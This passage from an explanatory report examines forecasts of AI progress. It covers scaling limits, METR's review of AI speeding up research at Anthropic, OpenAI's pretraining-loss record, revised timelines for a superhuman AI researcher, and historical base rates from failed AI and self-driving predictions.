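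Benchmarks can fill some of that gap. Epoch finds that once performance on a task starts to improve with scale, it tends to keep improving predictably. But forecasters have no trend to extrapolate for tasks where performance hasn't started to improve. The law itself is also only a pattern in past data. Hobbs and colleagues note that theory partly explains it but doesn't guarantee that further scaling will bring useful gains.

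### What became of predictions of a plateau

In late 2024 many people said that scaling had hit a wall, meaning that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than developers had hoped. Hobbs and colleagues also found some signs of this. Air Street Press recalls that the talk seemed to come from staff at leading AI companies as well as critics.

Developers then put more compute into reasoning, both in training and while a model works on its answer. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The claim may have been right about the returns to one method, but it was wrong as a forecast for AI as a whole. Progress in pretraining also picked up again. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 than standard scaling laws would suggest,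 according to METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026).

Hobbs and colleagues warned that gains from reasoning training seemed less general than those from pretraining, and that compute for reasoning training would probably grow more slowly by 2026, once it approached the total available for training. Epoch's index was still on its faster trend in November 2026. It is still unclear how general the gains are, since the clearest ones have come in mathematics and programming.

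In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years" because of hardware limits. He argued that moving data around a chip had become the bottleneck, that GPUs (the chips most AI runs on) had stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018, and that later gains came from one-off tricks such as less precise arithmetic. Without better chips, he argued, each further step in AI would cost exponentially more.

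Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity, and that the models available at the time had been trained on older hardware. This leaves real but limited room for improvement, since going from 20% to 100% would multiply useful compute by five, which is one year of growth at the current rate.

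The evidence since then favours Fu on chips. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Dettmers was right that gains come in bursts, since performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Better use of hardware also helped the capacity to run AI agents grow 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Dettmers' shorter deadline has now arrived and training compute is still on its fivefold trend, but his longer deadline is the end of 2027.

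Gary Marcus says that his essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" was only about pure scaling, meaning larger models without other techniques. Rapid progress from reasoning and software tools doesn't refute that claim, but the claim also gives little support to a forecast that AI will plateau, because developers no longer rely on scale alone. Marcus also compares people who extend METR's curve to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects it to keep doubling until college. The comparison shows that exponential growth ends, but not when it will end for AI. AI has no known equivalent of an adult weight, so the date has to be estimated from limits such as those on power and chips.

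CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted its pass rate on programming problems from about 65% to 75%. It projected 80% for $1 billion and only 90% for $1 trillion, a pattern of diminishing returns. In log-odds, the gain per tenfold increase in budget is 0.48 for the first step, 0.29 for the second, and an average of 0.27 for the last three. Returns on this scale fall once and then hold nearly steady, though each step still costs ten times as much as the one before.

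CSET noted that record pass rates already exceeded these projections, because people had found better ways to use existing models. It also saw early signs that the growth of training compute was slowing, but Epoch's figures through 2026 show no lasting slowdown. CSET's arithmetic about scale was reasonable, but as a forecast of what AI would achieve, it left out improvements that didn't depend on scale.

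### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues set out four paths for AI to 2030, using evidence available up to October 2025, but attach no probabilities to them. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between slower and continued progress, but all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. In the table, the task length is for software work at a 50% success rate, and the last column adapts their reasons for and against each path.

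| Scenario | Assumption about time horizons | Software tasks in mid-2030 | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | They double once more, then stop | 4 hours | Several new frontier models in a row bring no gain on unsaturated tests; investment collapses |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Doubling times lengthen; gains stay within mathematics and code; chips or power fall behind plans |
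| Progress continues | They keep doubling at the 2025 rate | 24 days | Doubling times hold steady; compute stays on trend; memory and reliability improve |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month | Doubling times keep shrinking without faster growth in compute; systems learn new skills on the job |

Software has already passed the level in the first row. Even the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours. Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 16 hours, or two working days, which is the level for 2030 if progress slows. If the paper counts 24-hour days, Mythos Preview is at least a third of the way there. These results rule out a stall in software beginning in 2025, but not a later one. Hobbs and colleagues say that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. The tightest limits on power might also start to take effect that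 year.

Other abilities may improve at different rates. The paper projects that if progress continues at the 2025 rate, by 2030 AI will handle computer-use tasks of more than a month, but only two-day tasks with a simulated robot arm. One variant of that scenario is "digital-only AI", in which systems do most professional work on a screen but remain poor at physical jobs. Anyone who forecasts continued progress should therefore specify the kind of work and check the evidence for it separately.

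## Checking whether AI is speeding up its own development

How fast AI can improve depends on chips, power, money and research. Research is the hardest of these to forecast, and AI now does part of it. If AI makes research faster, the next model arrives sooner and can help more with the one after that. The extreme form of this feedback loop is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human help. Any forecast based on past growth would be much too slow if the loop were strong, but a weak loop could produce a burst of progress and then fade.

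Someone who says the loop has begun is claiming that progress has sped up, that AI is the cause, and that each improvement will bring a further speed-up. Evidence for the first two claims is much easier to find than evidence for the third.

### When the loop would speed up or stall

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, half of it spent writing code and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes 7.5 weeks. If coding becomes ten times as fast, it takes 5.5. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take five weeks, so research could at most double in speed. In general,

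speed-up = 1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

where b is the share of the time that AI can't shorten, and s is how many times faster AI makes the rest. If b is a half, the speed-up can't pass 2. If b is a tenth, it can approach 10.

Research also gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, so AI can help a lot without making progress accelerate. In the invented figures below, the first generation of a model takes 12 months to develop, and each later generation needs 20% more work than the one before.

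| Effect of AI on research | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 |
| Each generation makes all research 10% faster | 12 months | 13.1 | 14.3 | 15.6 |
| Each generation makes all research 50% faster | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Each generation makes coding 10 times faster but leaves the other half of the work unchanged | 12 months | 7.9 | 8.7 | 10.4 |

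The loop accelerates progress only in the third row, where research speeds up by more than the work grows. In the last row, the second generation arrives sooner than in any other, but progress then slows because experiments take as long as ever. A forecaster who had seen only the first two generations would probably expect progress to accelerate most in the last row. So one measured jump in the pace of progress isn't enough to show that the loop will keep accelerating.

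### What METR found inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up its research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staffing records and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

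The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

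The 95% interval doesn't include every source of uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. One explanation for the drop is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

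METR acknowledges that progress may also have been unusually slow in the baseline years. If Anthropic's normal rate was 30% higher than METR measured for those years, the acceleration would be about 1.5 times instead of 1.9.

The philosopher Toby Ord has a different objection, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls the strongest she has seen. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much bigger training run, and a bigger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord gets an acceleration of 1.4 times, below the 1.63 that dprkay got by redrawing the same chart. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a step up at Mythos and no other change in pace.

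The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the benchmark scores were the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a good reason not to treat Ord's 1.4 as a refutation, but readers have to trust METR about evidence they can't see.

All these estimates depend on tasks that a computer or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI give that warning some support, since agents there improved more slowly on real jobs than METR's trend predicted. But benchmarks can miss progress too. Rodriguez notes that improvement in Anthropic's mathematics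 scores had not sped up much even while AI was solving famous open problems.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI by itself would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. So the fact that it began at about the time Claude learned to write code by itself for hours is weaker evidence for the loop than it seems.

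AI helps mostly as an assistant, and people still make the most important contributions to training a model, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" from AI working alone. Rodriguez reports that early in 2026 Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research tasks from start to finish, and by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision.

Staff surveys suggest far larger gains. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median researcher surveyed at Anthropic in February 2026 said Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and that the average answer for Mythos Preview was four times. The Indian Express reports that by October, staff who used the best internal model estimated their gain at about 12 times, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

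METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The answers came from informal Slack polls that people put little effort into, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

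Experiments show why such answers need checking, but the experiments have flaws too. A METR trial found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, although the developers believed the tools were helping. A follow-up suggested that newer tools do speed people up, but it probably understated the gain because developers chose which tasks to submit. One told METR (2026) of leaving out tasks that AI could finish in two hours, for fear of having to spend 20 hours doing them by hand. In METR's *Featured Research*, 349 technical workers outside Anthropic reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. That is far below 12, though most of these workers were presumably using weaker models.

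Researchers can also measure how much code people produce, which doesn't depend on their impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in the years before AI agents. Anthropic called that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Coding is only part of research, and AI can write more lines than a task needs.

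Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, argued that the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and each unit of research needed a fixed amount of each, they would have no use for more than twice as much code, yet they produce eight times as much. A commenter replied that a team might test more ideas in code and find good ones about as often as before. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

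Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the steps between faster researchers and faster progress. Like Whitfill and colleagues, Cotra multiplies training compute by the efficiency of algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in improving algorithms, then

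growth in algorithms = √(labour × experiment compute)

and making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Keeping up the faster pace takes more still, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's rough total is ten times, close to what Anthropic's staff reported.

The same steps show that a large gain in coding may produce only a modest gain in overall progress. If coding and other work also combine by multiplying, with equal weight, eight times the code is worth √8, or about 2.8, times the labour. That makes algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. This estimate leaves out any help AI gives with the rest of a researcher's work. Cotra's match between ten and 12 is less impressive than it looks, because other reasonable assumptions would give four or 20, and METR gives the 12 so little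 weight.

Some people who doubted the staff's answers have changed their minds about the overall pace. In April, Greenblatt explained in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be just as willing to give up its AI if its technical staff could instead do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. He considered that very unlikely, and he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. After reading METR's study, he said he had been seriously wrong.

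### Bottlenecks and hidden evidence

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within 12 months, such as a shortage of training compute, experiment compute, data or new ideas for algorithms. It found no significant obstacle, but it isn't confident, because its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Having found no such obstacle, METR sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further.

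In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards thinking that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI is better at it than he had realised and is improving faster. He moved only moderately towards thinking that progress will then keep accelerating without more compute. He thinks a doubling from extra labour rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but not the more plausible view that compute will become a limit later. Some algorithms may also work only at a larger scale, so that researchers can't find or use them until the next big computer exists. In the example with half the work fixed, research runs 1.8 times as fast just before progress starts to slow, which fits his caution.

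Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning on either the causes or the bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.

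METR's judgement deserves some but not unlimited trust. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions.

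Anthropic's later statements match METR's assessment of the pace. The threshold in the company's safety policy is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than two. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private data, which is much too close to two to be sure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said in its filing to sell shares that it has crossed it, according to Rodriguez. The policy then calls for stronger security and monitoring, which gives Anthropic a reason not to say so, though investors may also like to hear that progress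 is fast.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, was released on 22 November 2026. It gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code, which was kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had an average loss of about 0.99 per token (a short chunk of text), meaning it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, or 40%, and the newest models are below 0.8, or above 45%.

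Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI's models began solving mathematics problems that had long been unsolved at a loss of about 0.76, and the company expects further major abilities at about 0.70. The fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

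The ratio is so large partly because the old rate was so low. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. In those years OpenAI's progress came mostly from reasoning and other training after pretraining. The pseudonymous commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and used two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the steep fall since February comes from a backlog of research, and it should slow when the backlog runs out.

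OpenAI's explanation is similar. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company credits the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. The record is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has sped up, but weak evidence that AI caused the speedup. Pachocki expects automation to matter more in the future, and thinks an avalanche of advances could come as soon as 2027.

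The measurement also has problems. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The newer one tends to produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the figures understate its progress before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast with what came later. OpenAI also admits that the test set is small. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI adds that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its loss, and that nobody knows how low the loss can go.

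Broader measures don't show the same break. On 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone tests this hypothesis, forecasts shouldn't treat a sevenfold change in loss as a sevenfold change in capability.

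### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, revised its forecasts five days after METR's study came out. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the study that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts that put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model, which used their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions.

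Their main forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher". A company has one when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They used several methods to date it:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
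| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much research help each extra point on the capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Run their full model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

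All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of that year. Before METR's study, Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, thought there was an even chance it would arrive by the end of 2028.

The six methods mostly agree, but their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Most of them depend on METR's study, Anthropic's index or what Anthropic's staff report about themselves, so a mistake in any of these would shift several dates together. The straight-line methods are less speculative because they don't assume that the loop is compounding, but they do assume that the pace since late 2025 will last.

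The February 2027 date is the most fragile. The researchers got it by keeping only runs that were very unlikely under their model. Those runs match METR's figure because their settings are unusual, and the same settings determine how quickly later events happen. When the researchers also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. They haven't worked out why the model went wrong, and they call their analysis of the question highly preliminary.

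A result that was almost impossible under a model is a reason to doubt the model and to recheck the measurement. METR's range goes as low as 1.3, and if AI accounts for 80% of a 1.3-fold acceleration, AI alone contributes a speedup of only about 1.24 times. Starting from 1.7 leaves out that possibility. Greenblatt and Shlegeris also shortened their forecasts after the study, but they were reacting to the same redacted document, so their agreement adds little independent support.

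These dates are close enough to test soon. If AI's effect on its own development is compounding, the pace of improvement on Anthropic's index should keep rising through 2027, and AI should take over more research tasks without people having to correct more of its work. If Mythos brought a one-off jump, or experiments are starting to limit progress, the pace should settle or fall back even while staff keep reporting larger gains.

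## What predictions made before 2020 teach about base rates

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and the early deadlines all passed without it. Sceptics cite this record against newer forecasts, such as the AI Futures Project's for 2027. The result of this base-rate argument depends heavily on the reference class, the group of past forecasts used to calculate the rate.

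### What the founders of AI predicted

The most quoted failures come from a speech Herbert Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, on behalf of himself and Allen Newell, another AI pioneer. Simon and Newell (1958) predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or, in the full wording that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". The second option is so loose that the prediction is hard to score.

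At the time, the mathematician Richard Bellman considered the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, according to Simon and Newell's *Reply* (1958).

Simon's broadest forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. In the same passage, Simon distinguished what machines could do from how the economy would use them. He expected people to keep jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, where machines would have the smallest advantage. Even with that distinction, the forecast was wrong, because machines could not do all human work by either date.

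Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". The statistician I. J. Good went further and expected a machine that could design better machines, setting off an explosion of scientific progress. In 1962 he guessed this would happen in 1978. By 1970 his guess was about 1994, give or take ten years, so the predicted date had slipped by 16 years in only eight years.

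| Forecast | Deadline | Result at the deadline | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Failed | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | Failed | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra, in 1996 |
| A computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | Failed | Arguably the 1990s, with David Cope's programs |
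| Most psychological theories are programs or statements about them | 1967 | Failed | Still false |
| Machines can do any human work (Simon) | 1980 | Failed | Still false, especially for physical work |
| Machines design better machines and science explodes (Good) | 1978 | Failed | AI helps to build its successors, but people still direct the work |
| Few kinds of thinking are beyond machines (Minsky) | About 1997 | Failed | Arguable today |

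The most extreme quotation from this period probably doesn't belong in the table. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article, which misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

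### The funding cuts

The disappointments led funders to cut their support. In 1966 a US advisory committee found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect", and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. Funding for neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, largely disappeared after Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that simple versions had severe limits. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on the field for the British authorities, who then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The US military's research agency cut its AI spending around the same time.

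The committee was right about the immediate future. But today's language models are neural networks, and they translate scientific papers well, so both abandoned lines of research eventually succeeded.

Historians disagree about how severe this first "AI winter" was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, describes 1975 to 1985 as boom years because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. By the early 1980s companies were buying expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists. One of these systems was saving Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Senior researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the peak of this boom, to warn each other about inflated expectations. The market for expert systems collapsed a few years later.

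Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement about AI in the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial products. If so, the collapse that followed is a useful precedent for whether AI investment can fall suddenly. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because few people were making any. One search found only three published forecasts of that kind from 1971 to 1992.

### How common the early optimism was

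Muehlhauser investigated whether the famous quotations were typical. He found over-optimism between 1956 and 1973, but also prominent people who didn't share it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, heard Minsky and John McCarthy make the optimistic case in person in 1961 and wasn't persuaded.

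The best evidence is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later. Nearly three quarters therefore avoided the mistake of expecting it within 20 years, which people now attribute to the whole field. The survey came late in the optimistic period, though, and some respondents might have given a more hopeful answer ten years earlier.

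Muehlhauser guesses that, had he been an outsider at the time, the optimists might have persuaded him if he had read for less than 15 hours, mostly with their guidance, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that hindsight makes this impossible to check.

### Sceptics whose predictions failed

Mortimer Taube, a librarian who wrote an early book against AI, argued in 1961 that translation needs intuition and that computers can't have any. He was wrong about what computers would be able to do, whether or not anyone calls that ability intuition.

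The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is the best-known example. His 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* attacked the field's claims, including those about chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to an MIT chess program. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) counts his view of chess as too pessimistic. But Dreyfus often wrote that "digital computers" couldn't do something when he meant computers programmed with the methods of the time. Muehlhauser, who had expected to find the report weak, judged its criticism of those methods largely correct and its reasons roughly right. He also lists Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), which includes Dreyfus's criticism as one of its five cases, among the works that credit Dreyfus with being right on many points. So whether Dreyfus counts as a success or a failure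 depends on which of his claims someone scores.

Keenable's page lists 44 missed predictions by 30 people and classes only two as too pessimistic. The list includes only predictions with deadlines, which sceptics seldom give, so it doesn't show that optimists are wrong 21 times as often as sceptics. For example, "Computers will never have intuition" has no deadline, so it couldn't be listed as a miss even after years of good machine translation.

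### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 dates

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a much larger collection, 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. The dates often differed by 50 years or more. They also clustered 16 to 25 years ahead, close enough to sound important but too far off to be proved wrong soon. That range included 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had clustered in much the same way.

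The study also tested the joke that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the joke has little support.

The study's finding that experts did no better than amateurs, which people still cite, came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016) explains that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala instead used a column that recorded how each prediction was reached, and its "expert authority" label covered both experts who gave no reasons and amateurs who relied on experts. Five people, including Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and amateurs, and the journalist behind the *Life* article was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

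Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. People working specifically on general AI put AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers, and 13% for everybody else. The groups are small, but the people working on general AI were the most optimistic, which could be because they knew more or because optimists are more likely to choose that job. We can't tell which from the data, so the correction removes the evidence that expertise is useless but doesn't provide any evidence that it helps.

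Armstrong and Sotala also have a theoretical reason for distrusting predicted dates for human-level AI, and it doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone predicting the first human-level AI has neither repeated practice nor quick feedback. Steady work is also easier to predict than a new idea. The paper's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem for which nobody could sensibly predict a solution date.

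### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten. The ten years ended in late 2026, and hospitals still employ radiologists. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by about half between 2016 and 2025. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

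Hinton's remark about radiologists combined three claims that should be judged separately. The first was that software would read scans better than people. Within five years, programs matched specialists in tests of particular tasks, such as finding one kind of abnormality, but these tasks are much narrower than reading whatever scan arrives. The second claim, which Hinton only implied, was that hospitals would then need fewer radiologists. This was clearly wrong, partly because radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. The third claim, that medical schools should stop training radiologists, was the worst. Training takes years, so if schools had stopped, a shortage would have appeared at about the time the software was supposed to take over.

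### Self-driving cars and a $500 bet

Self-driving cars have an even longer record of missed dates. The Volokh Conspiracy (2012), a law blog, quoted Smith, a Stanford fellow, as saying they had been "just 20 years away" since the 1930s. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, expected the public to have them within five years, according to *Notes on Autonomous Cars*. Elon Musk said in December 2015 that complete autonomy was about two years away, and in 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Also in 2016, John Zimmer, a founder of the taxi company Lyft, predicted that private car ownership would nearly end by 2025.

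The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a better prediction because he wrote down what would prove it wrong. In *A Bet* (2010), he wagered $500 against Ryan Avent, whose infant daughter would turn 16 in 2026. Avent would win if, on that birthday, somebody without a driving licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there. The car had to be available for sale or hire, and nobody could help guide it, on board or remotely.

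The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee won. That same month, Waymo, Google's sister company, was giving nearly 500,000 driverless rides a week in 10 cities, according to Cheeky Pint's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo* (2026). The public could hire driverless cars, but not for the journey in the bet.

Even a Waymo ride across San Francisco might not have met the terms of the old self-driving forecasts, because the cars sometimes rely on remote staff. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a power cut there in December 2025, when Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. At some of them, the cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks adds that "self-driving car" used to mean a car that a family could own and now usually means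 a taxi service, so people can call the old forecasts right or wrong depending on which meaning they use.

Lee won largely for the reasons he gave in 2010. He argued that turning a prototype into a product takes longer than people expect, that manufacturers would face large lawsuits after crashes, and that regulators would be cautious. He also expected the legal arguments to start in earnest only once the cars were nearly as safe as human drivers, which would add the legal delay to the technical one. But he was too pessimistic in doubting that consumers would have self-driving cars before the 2030s. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, about three years after Brin's date.

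Waymo's view supports Lee's. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president says that safe deployment takes more than better AI. By then the company had worked on the problem for over 15 years, and its cars had driven 200 million miles without a driver. Waymo has an interest in saying there is no shortcut, since it has a long head start on rivals hoping for one.

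Driving and radiology are regulated jobs in which a mistake can kill. That makes them a good reference class for AI doctors or pilots, but a poor one for uses that don't depend on a regulator's approval or on persuading cautious customers, such as an AI company using an unreleased model in its own research.

### How to build a base rate

1. Define the class before looking at the results. "AI hype" is too vague. "Dated forecasts by AI researchers that a machine will do a named task" is usable.
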